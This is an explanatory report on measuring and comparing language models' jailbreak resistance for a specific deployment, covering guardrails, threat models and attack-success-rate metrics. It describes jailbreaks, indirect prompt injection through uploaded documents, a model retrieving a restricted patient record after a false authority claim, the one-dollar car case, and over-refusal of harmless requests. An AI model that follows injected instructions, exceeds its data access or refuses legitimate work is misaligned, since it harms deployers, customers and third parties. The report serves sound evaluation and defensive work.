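# Comparing how well language models resist jailbreaks for a given use, and weighing safety against cost and fidelity

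## What is being compared: a model, its settings and its guardrails

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft letters and write code. The firms that develop them forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers, and the companies that deploy them usually forbid many more. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer or deployer has forbidden. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the amount an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models.

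An insurer might want an assistant on its website to handle a million conversations a month. Customers will ask what their policies cover, check on their claims and upload repair bills. The insurer does not want the assistant to promise payouts, disclose one customer's file to another, or write something vile that ends up in a newspaper. It can choose among many models, access most of them in more than one way, and add its own filters to any of them.

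The choice depends on safety, cost and fidelity. Safety here means how hard it is for users to get forbidden behaviour out of the assistant, and it is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Cost is the money and waiting time each conversation takes, including any filters. Fidelity is how fully the assistant still does its job of answering harmless requests accurately and as instructed. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, scores defences along much the same lines. It also points out that safety scores are not enough on their own, because a defence that always returns safe-looking but uninformative text can appear robust.

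### From message to reply

When a customer asks the insurer's assistant whether her policy covers a burst pipe, the model receives more than her question. The insurer's software first adds a system prompt, which gives standing instructions in ordinary language about what the assistant is for, what tone to take and what to avoid. Next come the earlier turns of the conversation, then her question along with any passages the software has fetched from the policy documents. If the assistant can use tools, for instance to look up a claim, the model also receives descriptions of the tools and the results they return.

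All of this reaches the model as one run of text. Because instructions and data share a channel, anyone who can supply data can try to supply instructions, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to this. Developers respond by training models to rank their inputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, gives the order as system, developer, user, assistant, tool, with higher-ranked inputs taking priority in a conflict. But models only learn this ranking in training, and no built-in mechanism enforces it.

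Around the model stand the guardrails, separate filters or classifiers that check what goes in or comes out. In AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the cloud company sets out the sequence for its own product:

1. The guardrail checks the customer's message against each of the deployer's policies, in parallel to save time.
2. If the message breaches a policy, the customer gets a fixed "blocked" reply, and the system discards whatever the model was producing.
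3. If the message passes, the guardrail checks the model's reply in the same way.
4. The guardrail replaces a failing reply with a fixed message, or masks the sensitive details in it. Any other reply reaches the customer unaltered.

Guardrails can check an agent, an assistant that acts through tools, at more points than a plain model. Microsoft lists four for its own platform: the user's message, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final reply. On a plain model, the deployer can also set a guardrail to label what it detects without blocking it. The text then goes through unless the deployer's own software acts on the label.

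### What refusal training does, and why users can talk a model round

Even without a filter, a modern model refuses many harmful requests because its developer trained it to. Training begins with pre-training, where the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up abilities, including some the developer doesn't want. Later stages shape how it uses those abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Refusal training is the part of these later stages that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

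This later training changes the model's behavior far more than its knowledge, so the model can usually still produce the answers it was trained to withhold. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on how models represent refusal, cites a finding by Du and colleagues that the training alters the model's internal refusal signal but preserves its representations of knowledge.

NIST gives two broad reasons why a user can get past a model's refusal training. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned to follow instructions and stay in character as well as to refuse, and an attacker can word a request so that those other behaviours override refusal. The second is mismatched generalisation. The model learns to handle far more languages, formats and codes than its refusal training covers, so it can interpret a request in an unusual form correctly and still not refuse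 it.

Refusal also seems to depend on only a small part of what happens inside the model. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who gets past the first few tokens (word fragments) of a reply can get past the defence. The paper also reports that Chen and colleagues attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour to as few as 5% of a model's neurons, and that Kazemi and colleagues bypassed the safeguards through a single neuron. For the insurer, these findings explain why refusal is fragile but don't describe an attack its customers could mount, because tampering with neurons requires access to the model's internals, which a customer in a chat window does not have.

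*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of the same fragility. A model turns its input into numbers. Chen and colleagues take the small change to those numbers that would push the model hardest from refusing towards answering, and subtract whatever part of it would also change how the model represents the request's harmfulness. In an ideal model nothing would remain, because refusal would depend only on harm. They prove that several fixed features of the usual model design contribute to this remainder unless exact conditions hold. The layers that do most of the model's computation would have to cancel those contributions while still producing useful answers for other users, so safety and usefulness compete. The proof rests on assumptions about how models represent harm, and it does not measure how vulnerable any particular product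 is.

Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to harmless cues that the model learned to associate with refusal during training. For example, a model may refuse to tell a policyholder how burglars get past a patio door, even though she is asking because she wants a better lock.

### Jailbreaks, injections, plain requests and mistakes

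How the insurer should fix a bad reply depends on whether it is a jailbreak or another kind of failure. Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak strictly. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation T, such as rewording the request or wrapping it in a story. The model then gives a reply R to the transformed request T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true, meaning that a person or another model decides that R fulfils the original request. The judge compares R with P rather than T(P) because the transformed request may look nothing like the original, and a model can answer it fluently without giving away anything harmful.

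An attack counts as a jailbreak only if the model would normally refuse the request. If a model answers a harmful request that is asked plainly, the remedy is better refusal training or a basic filter. Careful testers therefore try the plain requests as well. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests, did this partly because their experts had disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were. Every model declined nearly all of them when asked outright.

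MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, defines the Resilience Gap as the drop in a model's score from the plain test to the test under attack. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored lower under attack. A weak model can still have a small gap, because if it already answers harmful requests freely on the plain test, its score can't fall much further.

In the kind of prompt injection the insurer would face, the hostile instructions are in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a garage's invoice. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The user may be innocent, and may be the victim. Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a type of prompt injection. Two widely used catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, classify it that way, according to the security vendor Pillar Security. When an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine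 Learning* did the same, the programmer Simon Willison called it a misclassification. A vendor that advertises "prompt injection protection" may therefore mean protection against either attack or both.

Some jailbreaks are delivered in the same way as injections. For example, a policyholder might hide an instruction in a repair bill he uploads. This is a jailbreak because the user is the attacker, but the instruction arrives in a document, as it would in an injection. A filter that checks only typed messages would miss it.

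An assistant can make harmful mistakes without being attacked. If it wrongly tells a customer that she has flood cover, the insurer may lose more than it would from most jailbreaks, and no defence against attackers would have prevented the mistake. OpenAI's model card reports separate tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks, the ranking of instructions, and hallucinations (confident false statements).

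### Why a model's name is not enough

Published comparisons mostly list models by name, but the insurer will run a particular version of a model with its own settings, system prompt, tools and guardrails. Two such configurations can share a model name and behave quite differently under attack, most often because deployers get the model through different routes.

With a closed-weight model, the weights (the billions of numbers set in training) stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send text in and get text back. Timm and colleagues note that providers of such models usually add layers of defence beyond the model's own training. Outsiders cannot see these layers. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that disguised requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty messages with a refusal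 code, although the same test had shown how an earlier Claude model behaved. The paper concludes that filtering on the provider's side can change substantially from one model generation to the next.

A cloud platform may apply different guardrails to two models even when it sells them side by side. On Microsoft's Foundry, OpenAI's models come with default filters on messages and replies, including a detector for jailbreak attempts, and customers can adjust these filters. As of mid-2026, Claude models had no built-in content filtering at deployment on Foundry, and Microsoft told customers to configure their own. Anthropic's automatic safeguards still apply to Claude. InfoQ (2026) reported that these safeguards can flag content for Anthropic to review, so customer data leaves Microsoft's cloud in exceptional cases. This matters to customers with sensitive data, such as insurers that hold medical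 claims.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. OpenAI warns that some deployers of its gpt-oss models will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its own service. An insurer that downloads the weights and adds no safeguards relies on the model's refusal training and its own system prompt. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that developers cannot control access to open weights, and that anyone who has them can modify them to remove the safeguards. A customer using the insurer's chat window cannot alter the copy on its servers, but he can download the same model and practise attacks on it. NIST notes that some attacks developed on open models work even against closed ones.

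A model's settings are also part of what is being compared. Many models let the deployer choose how much they reason before answering, and Timm and colleagues report that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. In the decisive rounds, they ran their models at or near the highest reasoning level and called them directly, without agent software. An insurer that picks a low reasoning level to save money and connects the model to its claims database is using a setup they did not test.

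The guardrails in effect can change without anyone at the insurer intending it. On Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully replaces the one on the underlying model, so a team can tighten the model's guardrail without realizing that only the agent's applies. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters. Setting labels can also be confusing. Microsoft describes the "low" setting as the least restrictive, even though it flags content of low severity and everything above it.

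Differences in a published safety ranking may come partly from content filters rather than the models themselves. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) compares seven models on whether the code they write contains links to scam sites. When the researchers kept only the 637 prompts for which every model had produced code, which left out refusals by content filters, the safety gap between providers narrowed or disappeared. The models may therefore have been more alike than the products, although the prompts that no filter stopped may also have been the least likely to reveal differences between the models.

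Testers can also credit a guardrail with refusals it didn't produce. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) takes its title from the share of these credited refusals that actually came from the guardrail. The guardrails in that study either return a fixed refusal or pass the input on unchanged. If the input is passed on, any refusal comes from a later part of the system. The experimenters ran some of the tests on open-weight models they hosted themselves, to rule out a hidden vendor filter. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons accepts both bare models and systems with their filters, as OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* explains. Two different scores under one model name can therefore both be correct.

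The insurer therefore has to test the system it plans to run. The usual method is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its failures before outsiders do. In the automated version that NIST describes, one model writes the attacks, the target replies, and a judge scores the result. Microsoft advises testing for the specific model, application and deployment, and measuring again after adding filters. NIST cautions that such evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. Each result also needs a record of the model version and reasoning level, the system prompt and tools, the route, the guardrail and its thresholds, and the date. The date matters because a vendor may replace the filter after the test.

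## Defining the use: who attacks, what they want and what counts as failure

A red team needs to know which attacker to imitate and what to try to get out of the assistant. The insurer explains this in a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they will make. The insurer's staff already know most of this, such as who uses the website, what the assistant can look up and which mistakes lead to a complaint to the regulator.

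### Who can put text in front of the model

A first draft for the insurer might look like this:

| Person | What they control | What they might want | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Typed messages | An embarrassing screenshot, or a free general-purpose chatbot | The insurer |
| Logged-in policyholder | Messages, uploaded bills and photos, look-ups on their own claims | A written promise of payment, or a look at someone else's file | The insurer, other customers |
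| Garage or other supplier | Invoices that policyholders upload | Approval of an inflated bill | The insurer, the policyholder |
| Employee or contractor | The system prompt, the tools, the filter settings | Customer records in bulk | Customers |

The second column shows what access the testers need. If policyholders can upload files, a test that uses only typed messages misses a route open to real attackers. The tools a model can use can matter even more. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

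The insurer should also write down, for each row, how much effort the attacker is likely to make. A bored visitor may give up after ten minutes, while a fraudster who expects a large payout has reason to keep trying for days.

### Turning a policy into rules a judge can apply

Two judges could easily disagree about whether a given reply breaks an instruction such as "Don't give financial advice". Official rulebooks offer only limited help. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven public documents, including financial regulations, AI laws and the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave. By majority vote, a panel of three language models judged that an assistant could obey or break 489 of these obligations in a single reply or tool call. These made up 68% of the obligations in the AI developers' documents and 25% of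 those in the rules on financial conduct.

The difference arises because regulation mostly places duties on firms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, and no single reply can fulfil a duty about design. The insurer will have to turn such duties into rules about replies, and a person should check those rules. A human expert who reviewed a small sample of what the panel had kept agreed with 94% of the choices from developers' documents but only 67% of those from conduct rules.

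Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, offer a workable format. They break each rule into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the reply it governs) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). For each test request they then write a contract with two lists: R, what the reply must contain, and F, what it must not. If H is what the judge finds in the reply, the reply fails when

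R ⊄ H or F ∩ H ≠ ∅,

that is, when anything required is missing or anything forbidden is present. Suppose a policyholder asks whether the insurer will pay for her burst pipe. R might hold the relevant policy wording and an offer to open a claim, and F any statement that the claim will succeed. A bare refusal fails this test, as it should. Rhodes and Singer instead drop non-answers from the main score, so a model that declines more often can look more compliant.

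The contract also makes the judge more accurate. On 200 human-labelled replies, a judge model agreed with the human label 80.5% of the time with the contract, but only 56.5% when it had the company's full list of policies and had to work out which ones applied. With the full list, it caught only about a quarter of the bad replies. Even with the contract, it missed three in ten bad replies, so the failure rates it produces are probably too low.

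An insurer also needs to test its assistant's rules in combination, because testing them one at a time will make the assistant look more reliable than it is. Of 1,000 labelled cases from working chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy. Liu and colleagues tested five models on requests that combined several rules and on the same rules one at a time. The models failed 2% to 4% of the single-rule tests and 16% to 49% of the combined ones. The combinations were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday traffic, but none of the requests were attacks.

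### Writing the attack goals

An attack goal should be concrete enough that testers can tell whether they reached it. Examples are "Get the assistant to state that the insurer will pay a claim the policy excludes" and "Open test customer B's file while logged in as test customer A". Each goal needs a matching harmless request from real work, such as a customer asking for her own file, because a system that blocks both isn't useful.

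Testers can then vary how much pressure each request puts on the model. Rhodes and Singer generated four requests for each rule: a direct one, one set in a scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial one. The compliance score of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.21 lower on the adversarial requests than on the direct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of two Claude models did not fall. Because the judge was also a Claude model, Rhodes and Singer rescored stored replies with judges from Google and OpenAI. One model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 across the three judges, but the order of the models hardly changed. They had too few cases to tell whether the drop under pressure would also appear with a different judge.

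Attacks can be simple. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) turns nine policies of a technology company into 225 requests, and in some of them the user hints that he holds an important position in the organisation. In one test from *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B called a tool to retrieve a full restricted patient record after a user claimed to be a senior physician. In another test, a model stated a condition for looking up a client's sensitive data, then looked it up without enforcing that condition. A judge who read only the text of that reply might have passed it, so the insurer's testers also need to log and score tool calls.

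### Forbidden everywhere, or forbidden here

Almost every deployer would want to stop some attacker goals, such as getting instructions for building a weapon. Other goals break only a particular deployer's rules, such as getting the model to make a binding offer, give advice the firm isn't licensed to give, or reveal one customer's record to another. Refusal training covers the first kind, but model developers cannot train for a deployer's rules if they have never seen them.

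Standard filters also miss replies that break a business's own policies. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, an NVIDIA project, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) generated 300 policies for realistic business uses in 30 industries and asked six models to break them. When the models had not received the policy, 10% to 19% of their replies clearly broke it. An ordinary moderation model, trained to detect content such as violence and abuse, flagged at most 0.4% of the replies as unsafe.

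Putting the policy in the system prompt cut clear breaches to between 0.2% and 3.9% of replies, but an automated attacker that could try five strategies per rule, adapting over up to seven turns, still got the models to break between 25% and 84% of the rules. The exact figures should be given little weight, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators on a sample of 26 replies. The blind spot is likely to last longer, because a general filter doesn't have this particular assistant's rules, such as the ban on promising a payout.

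This suggests that the insurer can rely on published tests for universally forbidden content, and it may have little choice. Rhodes and Singer left 88 rules out of their tests because testing them would have meant asking for content that the model providers' terms prohibit. No published test will contain the insurer's own rules, so its red team should spend most of its time on those.

### Where the line is hard to draw

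A company that tests its clients' computer security needs exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in software. Most deployers would forbid such code, but for this company a refusal is a failure. It must instead prevent attacks on systems its clients don't own. The code may be identical in both cases, so a judge who sees only the code can't tell them apart. The rule has to refer to something the deployed system can check, such as a list of targets in a signed contract. Varshney and colleagues excluded uncheckable rules from their tests, such as one that allowed medical advice if a physician had authorised it.

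The security company also cannot waive the developer's rules. If the developer forbids exploit code for all its customers, no system prompt will reliably get the model to write it, so the company should check those rules before it compares attack success rates.

A clinic has a similar problem with overdoses. A nurse may need to know at once how much paracetamol is dangerous for a small child, and a patient in crisis may type almost the same question. The clinic probably needs separate configurations and policies for staff and patients. Varshney and colleagues give a similar example from law, where an assistant for the public must avoid legal advice while one for lawyers should reason freely about cases. Even the pat ​ients' version should not ban the subject of overdoses. Its rules might require details of emergency help and forbid any encouragement to overdose. The list of things every deployer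 must forbid is therefore shorter than a general safety benchmark's categories suggest.

The best-known breach of a deployer's own rules happened in December 2023 at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California. Chris Bakke got the assistant on the dealership's website, which ran on ChatGPT, to agree with anything the customer said, and then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* entry records the reply: "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." The entry lists the dealership as both the deployer and the party harmed, and OpenAI and a company called Fullpath as the developers.

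The story is based on screenshots. The Autopian, a car website, tried the chatbots about a day after the flaw became public and found that they now refused questions unrelated to cars. The one-dollar reply contains nothing violent, obscene or dangerous for a general safety filter to stop. Strictly speaking, the trick was a jailbreak only if the assistant would have refused a plain offer of a dollar.

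### The argument that most firms need not care

Blue41, a security company, writes in an undated article, "Companies do not care about jailbreaking, and we cannot (entirely) disagree!" It argues that attackers have easier options, such as downloading an open model whose safeguards someone has already removed, and that a jailbreak yields little that search engines and textbooks don't already offer. A deployer might add that a user who obtains forbidden text harms only himself. If all of that is true, the deployer loses nothing when a jailbreak succeeds.

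This argument is decent when applied to universally forbidden content. Someone who wants help with malware has little reason to go through an insurer's website, unless the model behind it is much more capable than free models.

The argument fails once the assistant has tools, because downloading a model doesn't give an attacker access to the insurer's claims system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which people attacked agents built on 22 models. Their 1.8 million attempts produced more than 60,000 documented breaches of the agents' deployment policies, roughly one for every thirty attempts. Blue41 itself expects the risks to grow as models take over payments and communication.

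A user can harm other people as well as himself if he gains access to their data. If a policyholder gets hold of a stranger's medical claim, for example, the stranger is harmed without having taken part in the conversation. Data can also leak without an attacker. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested agents for such leaks during routine work (Singapore AISI, 2026).

Liability is also a concern because, as Rhodes and Singer point out, regulation binds the firm even when the regulated act is something said to a customer. If a customer coaxes the assistant into recommending an unsuitable policy, he can show the regulator the transcript. The insurer could reply that he tricked the assistant. That is easy to believe when a chatbot has agreed to sell a car for one dollar, but much less convincing when the assistant has promised to pay a plausible claim.

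Publicity is the remaining weakness. Anyone can type out a joke contract for a one-dollar car, but it is worth sharing only if a real dealer's chatbot produced it. According to Colombia One, Bakke's post drew more than 20 million views.

The argument holds for some deployments. A jailbreaker would gain very little from an assistant that helps staff draft letters if it has no tools or customer data and an employee reads every letter before it goes out. The insurer's website assistant is more exposed because it is open to the public, has tools and customer data, and sends replies that no employee has checked.

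### Two tests built from policies and uses

Two published tests start from written policies or workplace tasks, as the insurer's own test should. Both come from vendors with a commercial interest in showing that models fail.

Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, describes a test by Aymara, which makes evaluation software. The software generated 25 prompts for each of ten short written policies. Contreras put all 250 prompts to 20 commercial models in May and June 2025, mostly on default settings, and the same software scored the replies as safe or unsafe. After a second AI system found the scoring of 24 prompts inconsistent, Contreras dropped them, leaving 226. A human rater who could not see the automated scores then checked 226 of the replies and agreed with the software's scores on 93% of them.

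The average share of safe replies ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Scores varied more between policies, averaging 95.7% on misinformation, 53.8% on unqualified professional advice and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where even the best model scored only 45.5%. Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the test treated each model's ten policy scores as repeated measurements of one quantity, so the large differences between policies may have hidden real differences between models.

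The privacy score, which might alarm the insurer, is based on a policy that covers impersonation and invented details about real people. One of its prompts asked for song lyrics presented as coming from Adele's next album. A model can fail that prompt and still keep claim files confidential. The policy on professional advice is closer to the insurer's concerns, but it mainly requires a disclaimer, which wouldn't undo a promise to pay.

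Many of the prompts are also undisguised requests, so the scores measure what models refuse when asked directly more than how well they resist jailbreaks. Refusals counted as safe regardless of what the user needed. One of the discarded prompts asked how to make self-inflicted cuts heal faster, which a clinic would treat as a question about wound care.

*FrontierBreach* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, concerns attacks on agents. The company took office tasks from the GDPval benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added hostile material modelled on real attacks its researchers had found. The attacker's aims include stealing data, planting ransomware and tampering with systems. These attacks are more like the garage's doctored invoice than a policyholder arguing with a chatbot.

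Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. The leaderboard, which includes a later addition, ranges from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. The rate is 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 15.2% for Meta's Muse Wonder. The margins of error range from about two to seven percentage points, so the results distinguish Carbon from Muse Wonder but not from Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4.3%.

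PromptArmor advertises its attacks as more successful against leading models than those in rival benchmarks. Its percentages therefore measure how models fare against a selection of strong attacks, not the chance that any given invoice will hijack the insurer's assistant. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, which is another reason not to compare these results with FAR.AI's. On the leaderboard, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 50.0% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gives the insurer a reason to repeat its own test whenever it changes models.

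## Attack success rates and when two of them can be compared

PromptArmor's leaderboard, like most others, ranks models by attack success rate (ASR). Testers calculate it in several ways, and one set of results can produce very different percentages. Suppose the insurer's red team picks ten goals and tries five attacks on each, once per goal. Six of the fifty attempts work. A single attack accounts for three of the six, and together the six reach four of the ten goals. The team could report any of these figures:

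| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts | 6/50 = 12% |
| Per goal within k attempts (here k = 5) | Goals reached at least once ÷ all goals | 4/10 = 40% |
| Averaged over attacks | Success rate of each attack, then the mean of the five | 12% |
| Best single attack | Success rate of the strongest attack | 3/10 = 30% |

The per-attempt rate and the average over attacks match here only because the team used every attack equally often. If it had used the strongest attack for most attempts, the per-attempt rate would have been higher, while the average would have stayed about the same.

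Papers often don't make clear which figure they give. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that two well-known studies both report a "Top-1" rate but define it differently. In one, it is the share of goals that at least one attack reached, and in the other, it is the success rate of the best single attack. For the insurer's test, those would be 40% and 30%. If the team chose the best attack using the same ten goals, some of the 30% is luck, and the attack will probably do worse on new goals.

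The right measure depends on the attacker in the threat model. The per-attempt rate roughly fits a bored visitor who tries once or twice. For a fraudster who keeps trying for days, the insurer needs the rate of success within many attempts. The best-attack rate matters once somebody posts a working trick online and other customers copy it.

### From one attempt to fifty

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes per-attempt rates. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%.

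Attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, and no attempt affected any other, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the two chemical-weapons rates, that gives:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra (p = 1.4%) | Gemini 4 Neon (p = 5.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | over 99.9% |

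With one attempt, Neon looks four times as easy to jailbreak as Astra. With fifty attempts, it looks less than twice as easy, and with two hundred there is hardly any difference.

Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because some goals are harder to reach than others. Suppose Astra's 1.4% came from a tenth of the goals, with 14% of attempts succeeding on each of those and none succeeding on the rest. Fifty attempts at every goal would then reach about 10% of the goals, far below the formula's 51%. When goals differ in difficulty, the formula always overstates how many an attacker will reach with repeated attempts.

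Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread of difficulty when they sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Meta's older Llama 2 model. They tried 49 settings, which mostly control the randomness of the model's word choice, and collected 49 replies to each request under each setting. Under nearly all the settings, about 20% of individual replies counted as successes. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose as randomness increased. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance per try can become a probable success over 49 tries. Two configurations with the same success rate per attempt can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist a persistent attacker.

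Attackers also differ. Gray Swan runs a public contest called the Arena, where people attack models for prize money. One tally on its tracker covers 4,508 contestants who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages produced a break, but only 1,179 contestants, roughly a quarter, managed one. The average contestant sent more than 1,200 messages, so too few attempts probably doesn't explain most contestants' failure. An attacker who does find a break can refine and reuse it, which raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds, so the formula may understate the danger from that attacker.

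Arena counts each user message as an attempt. If an attacker spends nineteen messages building up a story and succeeds on the twentieth, his success rate is 5% per message but 100% per conversation. It is therefore risky to compare Arena rates with rates from a test that counts whole conversations. Comparing models within a single Arena challenge is fairer. In the challenge that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

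Effort can also be measured in time. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports how Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described the first Arena contest, held in September 2024. Contestants often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled contestants could usually break those too within about a day. A test that recorded only whether each model was broken within a day would have failed nearly all of them and hidden this difference, which matters a great deal when a visitor gives up after ten minutes. Fredrikson says the labs have made their models substantially more robust since then.

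### When a lower rate means a safer model

People usually read a leaderboard by inference: model A has a lower ASR than model B, so A is safer. That follows only if several things are true:

1. Both tests used the same definition of harm.
2. The attackers pursued the same goals, or goals of the same kind and difficulty.
3. The attackers had the same access and made the same effort.
4. The judge was equally accurate on both models.
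5. The testers collected enough data to rule out luck.

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft arrive at similar conditions by treating an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. They define a threat model by a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two ASRs are worth comparing only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable. They give the example of a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. Neither a statistical test nor a larger number of patients would make those figures comparable.

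The tests need not be identical. An insurer with English-speaking and French-speaking customers would have to write different attacks in each language, but could still compare the results if it applied the same definition of a forbidden promise to both. Even when the test is identical, a new model's score isn't comparable with the old one's if the developer's training data now includes the test questions. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason.

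### The same harm and the same goals

Many published tests count any answer to a "harmful" request as a successful attack, which works only if answering the request would do harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 such requests from a large study by Chu and colleagues, who had based them on the usage policies of major AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, the requests were counted as successful attacks 31% of the time on the most resistant model and 52% on the least resistant. In some categories the rate was 80% to 94%.

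The models were often answering reasonable questions. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be plainly allowed for two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden, not for it to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models, despite the company's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

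The insurer could easily make the same mistake. "Can you tell me whether my claim will be paid?" looks like an attack on the rule against promising payouts, but a model that answers "I can explain how we decide claims" doesn't break that rule. Before running a test, the insurer should check that fully complying with each request would break a rule.

Comparisons between kinds of harm are weaker still. Contreras's models scored far worse on privacy and impersonation than on misinformation, but this doesn't establish that models protect privacy badly. Nobody has matched the difficulty of the two sets of prompts, and one could be much harder than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues allow an exception when both sets come from real user traffic. The two rates then show how often each kind of failure occurs in practice, which is what most deployers want to know.

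Two models with the same composite safety score can differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so an insurer worried about attacks should look at the adversarial part separately.

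### The same effort

Differences in effort can be hard to spot because they often appear only in the details of a paper's method. Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on a version of Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established rival called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the descriptions of the two set-ups and found that Huang and colleagues had generated one reply to each request for GCG but 392 for their own method. Those 392 comprised eight replies under each of 49 settings, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% may owe more to the number of tries than to the method.

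GCG revises a string of characters many times, and the experiment had produced 500 versions of it for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tested 392 of those versions and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of them worked.

They also tried sending the same plain request repeatedly, without a jailbreak. With the randomness setting high, 50 tries per request gave a success rate of 83% on Llama 2, one of the safest models in the study by Chu and colleagues. The best of that study's 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%, and most of the others fell below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two experiments used different judges. Many of the 160 requests also weren't very harmful to begin with, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, anyone who reports an ASR within k attempts should also report the ASR for k plain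 repeats, so that readers can tell how much the jailbreak added.

Effort also includes the attacker's access to the model and the format of the attack. Cisco found, for example, that a model's single-turn ASR does not reliably predict how well it resists attacks over a conversation.

The largest difference in effort is between static and adaptive attacks. The tester fixes a static attack in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker watches how the target responds and revises the attack. Timm and colleagues classify an attack by whether it changes in response to the particular target. If a language model rewrites a request once without seeing any reply, the attack is static. A scripted follow-up message is also static, because the tester sends the same words whatever the target replies.

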